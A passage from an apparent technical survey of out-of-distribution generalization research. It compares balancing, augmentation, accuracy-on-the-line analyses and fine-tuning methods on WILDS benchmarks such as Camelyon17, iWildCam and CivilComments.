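| Living17 (new subtypes of animals) | Unseen attributes | 27.7 | 31.1 | 27.7 | 31.1 | 26.3 |
| ImageNetBG (new backgrounds) | Unseen attributes | 76.8 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 74.4 |

Large gains over ERM appear only with spurious correlation or class imbalance. On the two datasets with attribute imbalance alone, all four methods in the table score below ERM. Yang and colleagues conclude that no progress has been made on unseen attributes. A few methods scored higher than ERM on Living17, but those gains may be noise. Reweighting scored exactly the same as ERM there, as expected if the classes are equal in size. Resampling should then match ERM too, but its score differed, at 31.4%.

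A further experiment shows which part of the network needs balanced data. Yang and colleagues balanced the training of either the feature extractor or the classifier and averaged the change in worst-group accuracy over the datasets with each main type of shift:

| Main type of shift | Balanced feature extractor | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
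| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, ordinary training evidently produces useful features, but the classifier weighs them badly. Training a new classifier on the same features fixes this with little compute. Under attribute imbalance, the features themselves seem to need improvement, so a new classifier does not help. If the attribute is missing from the training data, balancing cannot help because there are no examples of it.

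CivilComments does not clearly fit this pattern. Koh and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points when they balanced the two labels, but when Yang and colleagues fully reweighted by class, it fell by almost four points. A milder version, which weights classes by the square root of the usual factor, raised it from 63.2% to 68.6%. ERM's worst-group accuracy was also seven points higher than in the WILDS comparison. Yang and colleagues used about 244,000 comments, while WILDS has 448,000, and they chose models by a different rule. Either difference could have affected the results, and the experiments do not separate their effects. The type of shift in a dataset is evidently not enough to predict even whether simple balancing helps.

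### Choosing models without group labels

Without group labels, LISA can no longer choose pairs by group, so its scores are identical to those of ordinary mixup on all 12 datasets. Group labels in training greatly helped methods such as Group DRO but made no difference to ERM.

Group labels matter less for validation than earlier work suggested. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training with an ideal rule that always picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. On average over six datasets, stopping at the best overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal, while stopping at the best accuracy on the worst class gave one only 1.8 points below. On CivilComments the gaps were 13.7 and 3.2 points. The worst-class rule needs only the toxic and non-toxic labels that every developer already has, not information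 about identities.

Across the trained models, however, higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is that share in the class where it is lowest. For example, a model can catch more toxic comments in every group by flagging more comments, many of them harmless. The choice of metric can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods even when the dataset and the shift stay the same.

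### Does colour jitter help or hurt on Camelyon17?

Wiles and colleagues write that colour jitter, which randomly changes an image's colours, harms performance on Camelyon17. In WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and colleagues raised ERM's accuracy on that dataset by 11 points with augmentation that includes colour jitter. Both teams used the official split and OOD validation set, but they tested different things.

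| | Wiles and colleagues | Sagawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | One operation at a time, or no change | A random flip, two of 13 operations and a masked square |
| Result compared with | The mean, apparently over all the operations | ERM without augmentation |
| Network | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
| Result | The colour operation was below the mean | Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.0% |

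An operation can score below the mean of the others and still be better than no augmentation, so the experiment by Wiles and colleagues does not establish that any operation is harmful. They also report that their standard augmentation, which includes colour jitter, generally improved performance. Chance could also have affected the scores. If scores varied between seeds as much as they did for Koh and colleagues, an average over five seeds would have a standard error of about three points.

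The gain that Sagawa and colleagues found is too large for chance, at about 3.4 standard errors with ten seeds per method. But it can't be attributed to colour jitter alone, because they did not test the operations separately. Each image receives two operations drawn from 13, so only about 15% of the images receive colour jitter. Several other operations, such as those for brightness and contrast, also change the colours, and some move or tilt the image.

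The kind of colour change probably matters more than whether there is one. In standard RandAugment, the set of operations that both teams used, the colour operation changes how vivid an image is. That makes all the colours in a slide stronger or weaker together. Hospitals differ in the amounts of particular dyes, which calls for another kind of alteration. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) describes one called stain colour jitter. Apart from a tiny constant that avoids the logarithm of zero, it changes the pixel values $x$ as follows:

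$$S = -\log(x)\,M^{-1}, \qquad x' = \exp\!\big[-(\alpha S + \beta)\,M\big].$$

The matrix $M$ describes how each dye absorbs red, green and blue light, so $S$ is the amount of each dye at each point. The random numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale and shift those amounts, and the second formula turns the altered amounts back into colours. $\alpha$ lies between $1-\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the change. The altered slide looks as if a technician had used more or less dye.

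Newer results favour such alterations. In *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026), a DenseNet-121 without pretraining reached 80.4% with light changes to the stain ($\sigma = 0.05$) and 88.4% with strong ones ($\sigma = 0.2$). With five seeds each, that gap is about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The paper's own method, which finds and trains on the stain changes that most harm the network's predictions, reached 93.9% and varied far less between seeds. Adversarial changes not specific to stains could lower accuracy.

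Koh and colleagues anticipated such an effect and planned two leaderboard tracks for Camelyon17. One track bars colour-specific techniques, so that general methods would not have to compete with methods that use knowledge about staining. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that strong augmentation greatly reduces the variation in test accuracy on this dataset but does not remove it. On balance, realistic changes to the stain help on Camelyon17, but the effect of ordinary colour jitter alone is still unclear.

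### Varying the parts of a method separately

Published methods often change several things at once, such as the loss, the pretraining and the network. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, by Napoli and Borin, separates the effects of these changes in more than 410,000 experiments. The task is to recognize activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The experiments combine four networks, 13 training objectives including ERM, five ways to initialize the weights, and four versions of each network's internal design.

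Napoli and Borin also compared two kinds of shift. In the cross-dataset tests, the people, phones and recording procedures may all change. In the cross-position tests, only the phone's place on the body changes, for example from the thigh to the upper arm. They measured how far apart two domains are by training a simple classifier to tell them apart and computing $2a-1$, where $a$ is its accuracy. The average score was 0.91 when only the position changed and 0.78 when the dataset changed but the position stayed roughly the same, so changing one factor can cause a larger shift than changing many.

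Alternative training objectives rarely beat ERM consistently. Pretraining on unlabelled sensor data helped in some settings, but Dynamic Domain Generalization, which alters the network, gave the clearest improvement of any single change. Combining changes often worked better than making any one of them alone, and some combinations improved results by more than the sum of the separate gains. These effects varied with the network and the type of shift, so a ranking of training objectives on one network may not hold on another. WILDS comparisons that fix the network for each dataset cannot show these interactions.

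Choosing the right checkpoint was also difficult. Napoli and Borin calculated how much they could have gained by using test-domain labels to choose checkpoints. For the full combinations, selection with training-domain data achieved only 53% of that gain across datasets and 26% across positions.

### Control and realism

Wiles and colleagues keep the pool of images the same, so they can attribute a change in the ranking to the shift. They can also vary the shift's strength by changing the number of images that break a correlation. Researchers can't do either with natural datasets. CivilComments has two kinds of imbalance at once, and Waterbirds has both of these and a spurious correlation, so we can't tell from a method's success on either dataset which problem it solved.

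A drawback of constructing shifts is that some are implausible. No group of hospitals supplies tumour images almost only from two sites and healthy tissue almost only from the other three. In the tests with spurious correlation and scarce data, Wiles and colleagues also split Camelyon17 at random, so every hospital appears in training and the original problem of generalising to a new hospital disappears. Their framework assumes that all combinations of label and attribute are equally likely at test time. This can be arranged for drawn shapes in several colours, but not for iWildCam, where most species never appear at most cameras.

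A single attribute also describes a real domain only crudely. The attribute "hospital" combines differences in the stain, the scanner, the patients and how pathologists prepare the tissue. Wiles and colleagues control how many slides come from each hospital, but not which of these differences affects the model. CycleGAN may copy a hospital's colours but miss subtler differences in its patients. In datasets of drawn shapes, the designer knows every factor and can change one at a time. This may partly explain why the results on the four simpler datasets did not carry over to Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

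## Studies across many trained models: accuracy, pretraining and fine-tuning

Wiles, Ye and their colleagues compared a fixed list of methods under different shifts. Other researchers leave each dataset as it is and test many models, often hundreds, to find out whether accuracy without the shift (ID) predicts accuracy under it (OOD). If it does, a developer who wants better accuracy on images from new cameras should look for a better general model before trying a training objective designed for shifts.

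### A nearly straight line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, including 592 on FMoW, 461 on Camelyon17 and 197 on iWildCam. Some were deep networks and others were older methods such as random forests. For each model they plotted the OOD score against the ID score, after converting both with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. The conversion turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost three times as much as one from 50% to 55%. On this scale, many datasets gave a nearly straight line:

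$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b .$$

On FMoW, the line accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models. The pattern held for both average accuracy and accuracy in the worst region. Larger networks, longer training and more training images moved models along the line but not off it.

A small mathematical model in the paper suggests why. Suppose two equally common classes have features centred at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu / (\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. Let the shift multiply the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and move the centres apart by $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ of length 1. Substituting the new values gives

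$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} .$$

The last fraction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 with 10,000 features, because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. All classifiers therefore lie close to one line. If its slope is 0.7, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has about 81.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 95% has about 87.5%.

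The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. If the models rely on stain colour and the new hospital's stain is misleading, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is no longer close to zero and their accuracies can deviate from the line.

### Weaker relations on iWildCam and Camelyon17

On iWildCam, one line accounted for 88% of the variation among networks pretrained on ImageNet, and a different line accounted for 54% among networks trained from scratch. Some of the scatter is probably measurement error, because many species have ten or fewer test photos and macro F1 gives them the same weight as common ones.

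Pretraining raised both scores on iWildCam and FMoW, but on FMoW the pretrained networks stayed on the same line as the others. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photos show objects from many viewpoints, which may help with new camera positions. Satellite images are always taken from above, so this variety would be less useful on FMoW. They did not test this conjecture.

On Camelyon17, OOD accuracy does not closely follow a linear trend with ID accuracy. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. A fitted line accounted for 40% of the variation, and averaging ten runs of each model barely changed that figure, so random seeds are not the whole explanation. When training stopped mattered more. The line accounted for 77% of the variation when training stopped at the best ID validation accuracy, and 46% when it stopped at the best OOD validation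 accuracy.

The test set may add to the scatter because its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. If each slide contributed equally, a network that failed on one could lose up to ten percentage points of accuracy. Miller and colleagues simulated this problem with ordinary photos by filling the data with near-copies of a few images. Near-copies in the test set increased the scatter in OOD accuracy much more than those in the training set.

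### What the line implies for special objectives

Where models' ID and OOD accuracies fall along a line, starting from a better general model raises OOD accuracy more reliably than changing the training objective. On FMoW, the four objectives that Koh and colleagues compared were within 2.3 points of each other, while a large CLIP model with ordinary fine-tuning scored about 15 points above the ERM baseline. Miller and colleagues recommend comparing a new method with the line, because a method that raises ID and OOD accuracy together may simply be a better way to train. A method shows robustness beyond that only if its models lie above the line, with higher OOD accuracy than their ID accuracy predicts.

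Being above the line is not always an advantage, though. If the classifier above, with 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy, guessed at random on half of all inputs, its accuracies would fall to 72.5% and 68.8%. The line predicts 66.2% OOD accuracy for a model with 72.5% ID accuracy, so guessing would move the classifier above the line while making it worse on both sets. A developer should look at the OOD score as well as the distance from the line.

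The line is also too imprecise to rank methods with similar accuracy. On FMoW it leaves 1.6% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about 13% of the standard deviation across models. If that standard deviation is 0.4 on the converted scale, the typical error is 0.05, or about two percentage points for a model near 50% accuracy. This is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four objectives.

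The correlation also does not prove that every way of raising ID accuracy will raise OOD accuracy. The line describes the models that Miller and colleagues trained, mostly with ERM, and a method outside that set might behave differently. They write that it is unclear whether improving ID performance is the only or even the best way to improve OOD performance.

### Inverse relations on Camelyon17 and CivilComments

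A different sample of models can produce the opposite pattern. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, retrained that layer with ten new seeds, and saved a copy after each of ten passes over the data. Among the 100 copies from one network, higher ID accuracy usually went with lower OOD accuracy, although the differences in ID accuracy were small.

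To cover a wider range, they also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty on the similarity of their gradients. For a linear layer, the penalty pushes the weights in different directions, so the layers rely on different features. In this larger set, OOD accuracy first rose and then fell as ID accuracy increased.

The trade-off disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the copies trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one chart. The points formed a vertical line because the models had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. A study that trains every model for the same time and pools different networks can therefore miss an inverse relation within each network. Even when copies of one network show an inverse relation, better networks may still do better on both ID and OOD data.

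They found inverse relations to some extent on four of five further datasets, including CivilComments. When they fine-tuned a small BERT language model on CivilComments, ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy usually peaked at different points in training. There was almost no trade-off when they trained only the last layer. On the fifth dataset, which is for predicting hospital readmissions, the two scores mostly rose together.

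A study that keeps only the model with the best ID validation score, as under DomainBed's training-domain rule, can't find a model that gives up some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy, so it offers no evidence about whether such models exist. But Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common these trade-offs are. They also note that the best methods on Camelyon17 exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments, so the trade-off doesn't limit what is possible on that dataset.

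### Can a benchmark on the line reward ignoring a shortcut?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line is a sign of a problem with the benchmarks. A method that ignores unstable correlations in the training data has nothing to gain if those correlations also help on the test data. For the test to be useful, spurious correlations must reverse or become sufficiently weak at test time, a condition Salaudeen also discussed in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*.

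An example with two features shows how weak they must be. A core feature averages +1 for positives and −1 for negatives in every domain, with a standard deviation of 1. A shortcut, independent of the core feature within each class, has the same averages in training, but its averages are $+s$ and $-s$ at test time. ERM gives the two features equal weight, so its ID accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 92.1%, and its OOD accuracy is $\Phi\big((1+s)/\sqrt{2}\big)$. A classifier that ignores the shortcut has an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, in every domain.

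| Strength of the shortcut at test time ($s$) | ERM, OOD accuracy | Ignoring the shortcut, OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 89.8 | 84.1 |
| 0.41 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.2 | 80.2 | 84.1 |
| −0.5 | 63.8 | 84.1 |

Ignoring the shortcut gives higher OOD accuracy than ERM only if the shortcut loses more than about 59% of its strength. With $s = 0.8$, the correlation is unstable, but a successful invariance method would still score almost six points below ERM on the benchmark. With $s = 0.2$, as the shortcut's weight increases from zero to the weight it has under ERM, OOD accuracy rises slightly from 84.1% to 84.6% and then falls to 80.2%, while ID accuracy rises throughout. Teney and colleagues saw the same rise and fall on Camelyon17.

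*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes a model trained to recognize collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that detected tubes would score well on a test set with the same share of treated patients, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

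The argument is convincing as a warning, but a line does not prove that a benchmark is free of harmful shortcuts. For example, when $s = -0.5$, a second ERM model with a better core feature (averages of ±1.5) has 96.4% ID accuracy and 83.4% OOD accuracy, compared with 92.1% and 63.8% for the first model. Both scores rise together, yet ignoring the shortcut would raise OOD accuracy by about 20 points for the first model and 10 for the second. An inverse relation appears only if the tested models differ enough in how much they use the shortcut, so researchers who use the line as a diagnosis need to include such models.

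Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks display accuracy on the line, so they consider those benchmarks misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. According to Stanford HAI, these include many image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, but the analysis found that spurious correlations are a concern in CivilComments. By their criterion, FMoW is a poor test for invariance methods because its models' accuracies fall so close to a line. CivilComments is a better candidate, which fits Koh and colleagues' finding that balancing the labels raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy somewhat.

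Calling FMoW "misspecified" means only that researchers shouldn't treat a score below ERM's as evidence that a method can't remove shortcuts. FMoW still measures how well a model handles later satellite images, and a developer who needs a model for that task should use the one with the best score.

### Harmful correlations hidden in an average

Even a dataset on the line can contain many examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with their OODSelect method. They trained many models on each dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimizer to choose a subset of a given size that made the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset as negative as possible.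 They checked the result on models not used to choose the subset.

The table gives the largest subset with a reported correlation of −0.3 or lower. The two Camelyon17 hospitals outside the training set were treated separately.

| Dataset | Models | OOD examples | Largest subset with an inverse relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, first hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Camelyon17, second hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
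| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |

On the full test sets, all of these correlations were positive. The Camelyon17 result seems to contradict Miller and colleagues, partly because the two studies use different standards. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line. The line in the earlier study accounted for 40% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 and so exceeds that threshold.

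Difficult or mislabelled examples do not explain the inverse relation in these subsets. Subsets made up of the examples that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, and random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set. The inverse relation weakened but did not disappear when the subset was chosen with some families of networks and checked with others.

Such a subset could also arise because some models give a particular answer more often than others do. If models with higher ID accuracy answer "tumour" less often at a new hospital, they will do worse on its tumour patches without relying on any shortcut. For a set of chest X-rays, the researchers found almost the same share of healthy patients in the subset (39%) as in the full data (38%), which makes this explanation less likely there.

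The optimizer looks for inverse relations, so the size of a subset does not measure how often a shortcut causes errors. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often an artifact" of combining different examples. In the published abstract, they write only that it "can be" one, which the evidence supports better.

### Fine-tuning without losing pretrained features

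Fine-tuning can remove some of a pretrained model's robustness. Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models directly to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photos, and found that they lost less accuracy on a new version of its test set than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models followed the usual linear trend between accuracy on the two test sets. Teney and colleagues found a similar pattern on CivilComments, where the trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was pronounced only when they fine-tuned the whole network. Several methods try to limit this loss of robustness.

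**Training the last layer first.** A pretrained network usually needs a new last layer for the new labels, which starts with random or zero weights. If the whole network trains at once, the large initial errors change the pretrained features. The alternative is to freeze the features, train the last layer until it works well, and then fine-tune the whole network.

Suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$ and the pretrained feature is $h = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The last layer multiplies $h$ by $v$, which should be 1, and in the training domain $x_2$ is always 0. Training the last layer first gives $v = 1$ and leaves no error, so fine-tuning the whole model afterward doesn't change the features. If $v$ starts at 0 and everything trains together in small steps, $b_1$ grows along with $v$ until their product is 1, at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. Meanwhile, $b_2$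 stays at 1 because $x_2$ is always 0 in training. The model is correct in the training domain, but in a domain where only $x_2$ varies, its predictions are 21% too small.

This method helps only if the pretrained features suit the task. If they lack something important, the error is still large after the first stage, so the second stage changes the features anyway. Kumar and colleagues took a related precaution on Camelyon17, where they froze only the first layer of a large CLIP model and raised accuracy by 13 points.

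**Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss (FLYP).** CLIP learned to match images with their captions. Ordinary fine-tuning discards the part of the model that reads text and adds a new last layer. FLYP keeps both parts and turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a zebra". If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $n$ pairs, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right).$$

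The first term of FLYP's loss rewards the model for picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards it for picking the right image for each caption. On iWildCam, with the same small CLIP network, FLYP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning was within the margin of error, and switching to a larger network helped far more than changing the loss. FLYP requires a model that pairs inputs with text, so it cannot be used with most networks for molecules or tissue slides.

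**Averaging several runs (model soups).** A developer fine-tunes the same pretrained model $k$ times with different settings and averages the weights, $\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \theta_i$. If the runs end close together, the output of run $i$ is approximately

$$f(x;\theta_i) \approx f(x;\bar\theta) + \nabla f(x;\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_i - \bar\theta).$$

The differences $\theta_i - \bar\theta$ add up to zero, so the average output of the runs is approximately the output of the averaged network. The developer gets most of the benefit of averaging the outputs of $k$ models while running only one. Averaging weights usually fails for networks trained from different random starts, because their weights are too far apart.

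Averaging models reduces errors that differ between runs, but it can't remove a shortcut that every run learned. On iWildCam, model soups scored about two points above an ERM entry that also used a large vision transformer, but both lost about 14 points at new cameras. On FMoW, a single CLIP model with a frozen first layer did better than model soups. Different teams trained these models from different starting points, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of averaging.

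### Do large pretrained models settle the ranking?

On Camelyon17, pretraining shrinks the differences between objectives. With an ImageNet-pretrained network and augmentation, 15 of the 16 methods in *OoD-Bench* scored within two points of each other. But results still depend heavily on how the network is fine-tuned, as the 13-point effect of freezing one layer shows. On iWildCam and FMoW, recent research mainly compares ways to fine-tune CLIP rather than objectives such as CORAL and Group DRO, so its rankings do not replace the earlier rankings of those objectives.

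For text, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used language models from BERT to GPT-2, and nearly half of the CivilComments test set still showed an inverse relation. These models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, so the results do not settle whether current models still need balanced labels to do well on small groups.

The same researchers also tested vision-language models that they had not fine-tuned. On the subsets where trained models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, the vision-language models showed strong positive correlations between the two, including 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. These models had not trained specifically on the ID data, so the ID and OOD data may have been equally new to them. Many of these datasets are also public, so the pretraining data may have included both.

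This second possibility affects every WILDS score from a model with undocumented pretraining data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* points out that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not explicitly address pretrained weights. The web text used to train a language model may include the comments in CivilComments, and the public code used to train a code model may include the repositories in Py150. This can matter even if no labels leaked. Unlabelled slides from the test hospital could help a network learn that hospital's stain, which is why WILDS has a separate track for methods that use such data.

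The available evidence does not suggest that leaked answers explain the best scores. CLIP scored only 11.0 on iWildCam before fine-tuning, which would be surprising if it had memorized the labels. For Camelyon17, Bao and Karaletsos pretrained their network only on slides from the three training hospitals, so its score of 93.8% without extra context cannot come from having seen the test hospital. For models with undocumented pretraining data, a cleaner test would use photos or slides that were still unpublished when pretraining ended.

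## Choosing a method in advance from what is known about the data

If method rankings differ because datasets violate different assumptions, then someone who knows how a dataset arose should be able to predict which method will do best on it. Ruling out methods whose assumptions the dataset violates is not enough, because CORAL did worse than ERM on RxRx1 even though RxRx1 meets CORAL's assumption about label frequencies. Some researchers use expert knowledge of a shift to decide how to alter the training data. Others train a model to choose among existing methods based on measurements of the dataset.

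### Altering only what should not matter

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues took the first approach in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. They sort the features of an input by whether they help to predict the label across all possible domains, and whether they vary from one domain to another. For wildlife cameras, this gives four kinds:

| | Similar at every camera | Varies between cameras |
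|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the species | The animal's body | Habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Does not help | The direction the animal faces | The exact position of trees |

CORAL and DANN push a network to ignore every feature that varies between cameras. These features include habitat, which helps identify animals at new cameras too, since an elephant is far more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. A targeted augmentation randomizes the position of the trees but keeps the habitat the same.

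When there are few training domains, details irrelevant to the label can appear to predict it. If the only camera that faces a forked tree happens to photograph mostly zebras, the tree predicts zebras. Training on more cameras will break that link, unlike training on more photos from the same camera.

Gao and colleagues make this precise for linear regression with unlimited data from each of $D$ training domains. The features that vary between domains have $p$ dimensions, of which only $k$ help to predict the label. Let $C$ be the extra error, compared with the best linear model, of a model that ignores all $p$. The average extra error in new domains is then

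$$\text{ERM} \ge C\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big), \qquad \text{all } p \text{ randomized} = C, \qquad \text{targeted} \le C\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{2(k+2)\log(4Dk)}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right).$$

The first bound applies when $D < p$, and it is the same for generic augmentation such as random flips. In the last bound, $\gamma^2$ is the variance between domains divided by the variance within them, and must be above 1. $r$ can be any number between 0 and 1 that satisfies $D > 2(k+2)\log(4Dk)/(1-r)^2$.

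Suppose that 5 dimensions help, 500 do not, $\gamma^2 = 10$, and there are 243 training domains, as in iWildCam. ERM's extra error is then at least 52% of $C$, while with targeted augmentation it is at most about 3.5% of $C$. The result assumes that the alteration randomizes exactly the right features and that new domains come from the same pool as the training ones. It also requires at least 29 training domains, even if only one dimension helps, so it does not cover the three hospitals in Camelyon17.

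### Three designs and their scores

For iWildCam, the algorithm cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty photo from a training camera that has also recorded that species. For Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues use stain colour jitter, which changes the apparent amounts of dye in a slide image. Their third dataset, BirdCalls, is not part of WILDS. It has 4,897 short recordings, and the test recordings come from three microphones not used in training. Here the algorithm pastes each call onto another recording from the same region and imitates changes in the microphone's volume setting.

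They also found that the Camelyon17 hospitals differ in cancer stage as well as stain. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had an earlier stage, while nearly half at the third had a later one. Stage affects how tumours look, so a penalty that makes the hospitals' features match may remove real signs of cancer. This could help explain CORAL's poor result on Camelyon17. Label shift cannot explain it, because the patches have balanced labels.

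The table gives scores in new domains, with macro F1 for the two animal datasets and accuracy for Camelyon17.

| Dataset | ERM | Best generic augmentation | LISA | CORAL | IRM | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 33.3 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 27.8 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.2 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | 27.8 | 31.8 | 29.4 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 37.8 |

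Targeted augmentation beat ERM by 6.3, 25.3 and 10.0 points. It beat the best generic augmentation by smaller margins (3.2, 15.2 and 6.0 points), but each was more than three standard errors.

A further experiment tested whether the alteration needs to preserve habitat. Pasting animals onto any empty background lowered the iWildCam score from 36.5 to 34.7, and ignoring regions lowered the BirdCalls score from 37.8 to 33.7. Preserving habitat therefore helps, but most of the gain over ERM comes from varying the background, whether or not the habitat is preserved.

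These results are not equally strong evidence that knowledge of the data predicts which method will do best. Stain colour jitter dates from 2018, before WILDS existed, so its success on Camelyon17 confirms a real prediction. The other two methods are weaker evidence because they were designed after researchers had studied how models fail on such data. All three datasets also have a nuisance feature that is easy to identify and alter, which is not true of the molecules in OGB-MolPCBA.

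Methods improve results less when the pretrained model is already strong. With a large CLIP model, targeted augmentation raised the iWildCam score from 43.5 to 45.5 and Camelyon17 accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%.

### Measurements instead of expert knowledge

Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, looked for a measurement that explains when pretraining on unlabelled data helps. Pretraining raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 65.2% to 91.4%, but macro F1 on iWildCam only from 30.4 to 31.2. They randomly altered images, trained a classifier to distinguish two sets of them, such as zebras at one camera and lions at another, and used its error rate as the "connectivity" of the two sets. According to earlier theory, pretrained features carry over if sets that differ only in class, or only in domain, have higher connectivity than sets that differ in both.

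| Dataset | Only domain differs | Only class differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |

Camelyon17 meets the condition and iWildCam does not, which matches the results. But these are only two datasets, and iWildCam misses the condition by just 0.005.

The same measurement does not explain why stain colour jitter works. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the first two values by the third to get two ratios that should rise with accuracy in new domains. On Camelyon17, both ratios were lower with stain colour jitter (7.25 and 29.0) than with no augmentation (7.50 and 94.5). A developer who relied on these ratios would have rejected an augmentation that gained 25 points.

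Wang and colleagues also propose an augmentation that needs no expert. It uses a Fourier transform to split an image into waves, whose strengths carry much of the colour and texture and whose positions carry the outlines. The method blends in wave strengths from an image in another domain, keeps the original positions, and then mixes in some of the other image's pixels. It reached 96.3% on Camelyon17 and 36.3 on iWildCam. Unlike the models in the table of scores above, these were also pretrained on unlabelled images, which alone gives 91.4% and 31.2. The augmentation therefore adds about five points on each dataset, and its iWildCam score only equals that of pasting animals without this pretraining. The mixing ratios still need tuning, and mixing pixels alone lowered Camelyon17 accuracy to 69.8%.

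### A model that picks the algorithm

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, trained a small neural network to choose an algorithm before any model has trained on the new dataset. It handles tasks with a yes/no label and a yes/no attribute, and three shares of the training examples describe the shift:

- for spurious correlation, the share in which label and attribute agree;
- for label shift, the share with the first label;
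- for covariate shift, the share with the first attribute value.

A share of 0.5 means no shift of that kind. Suppose 40% of photos show waterbirds on water, 10% waterbirds on land, 40% landbirds on water and 10% landbirds on land. The shares are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so only the backgrounds are unbalanced. The selector also receives the size of the training set and an estimate of how easily a model can detect the attribute compared with the label. In synthetic tests, it receives the number of input dimensions too.

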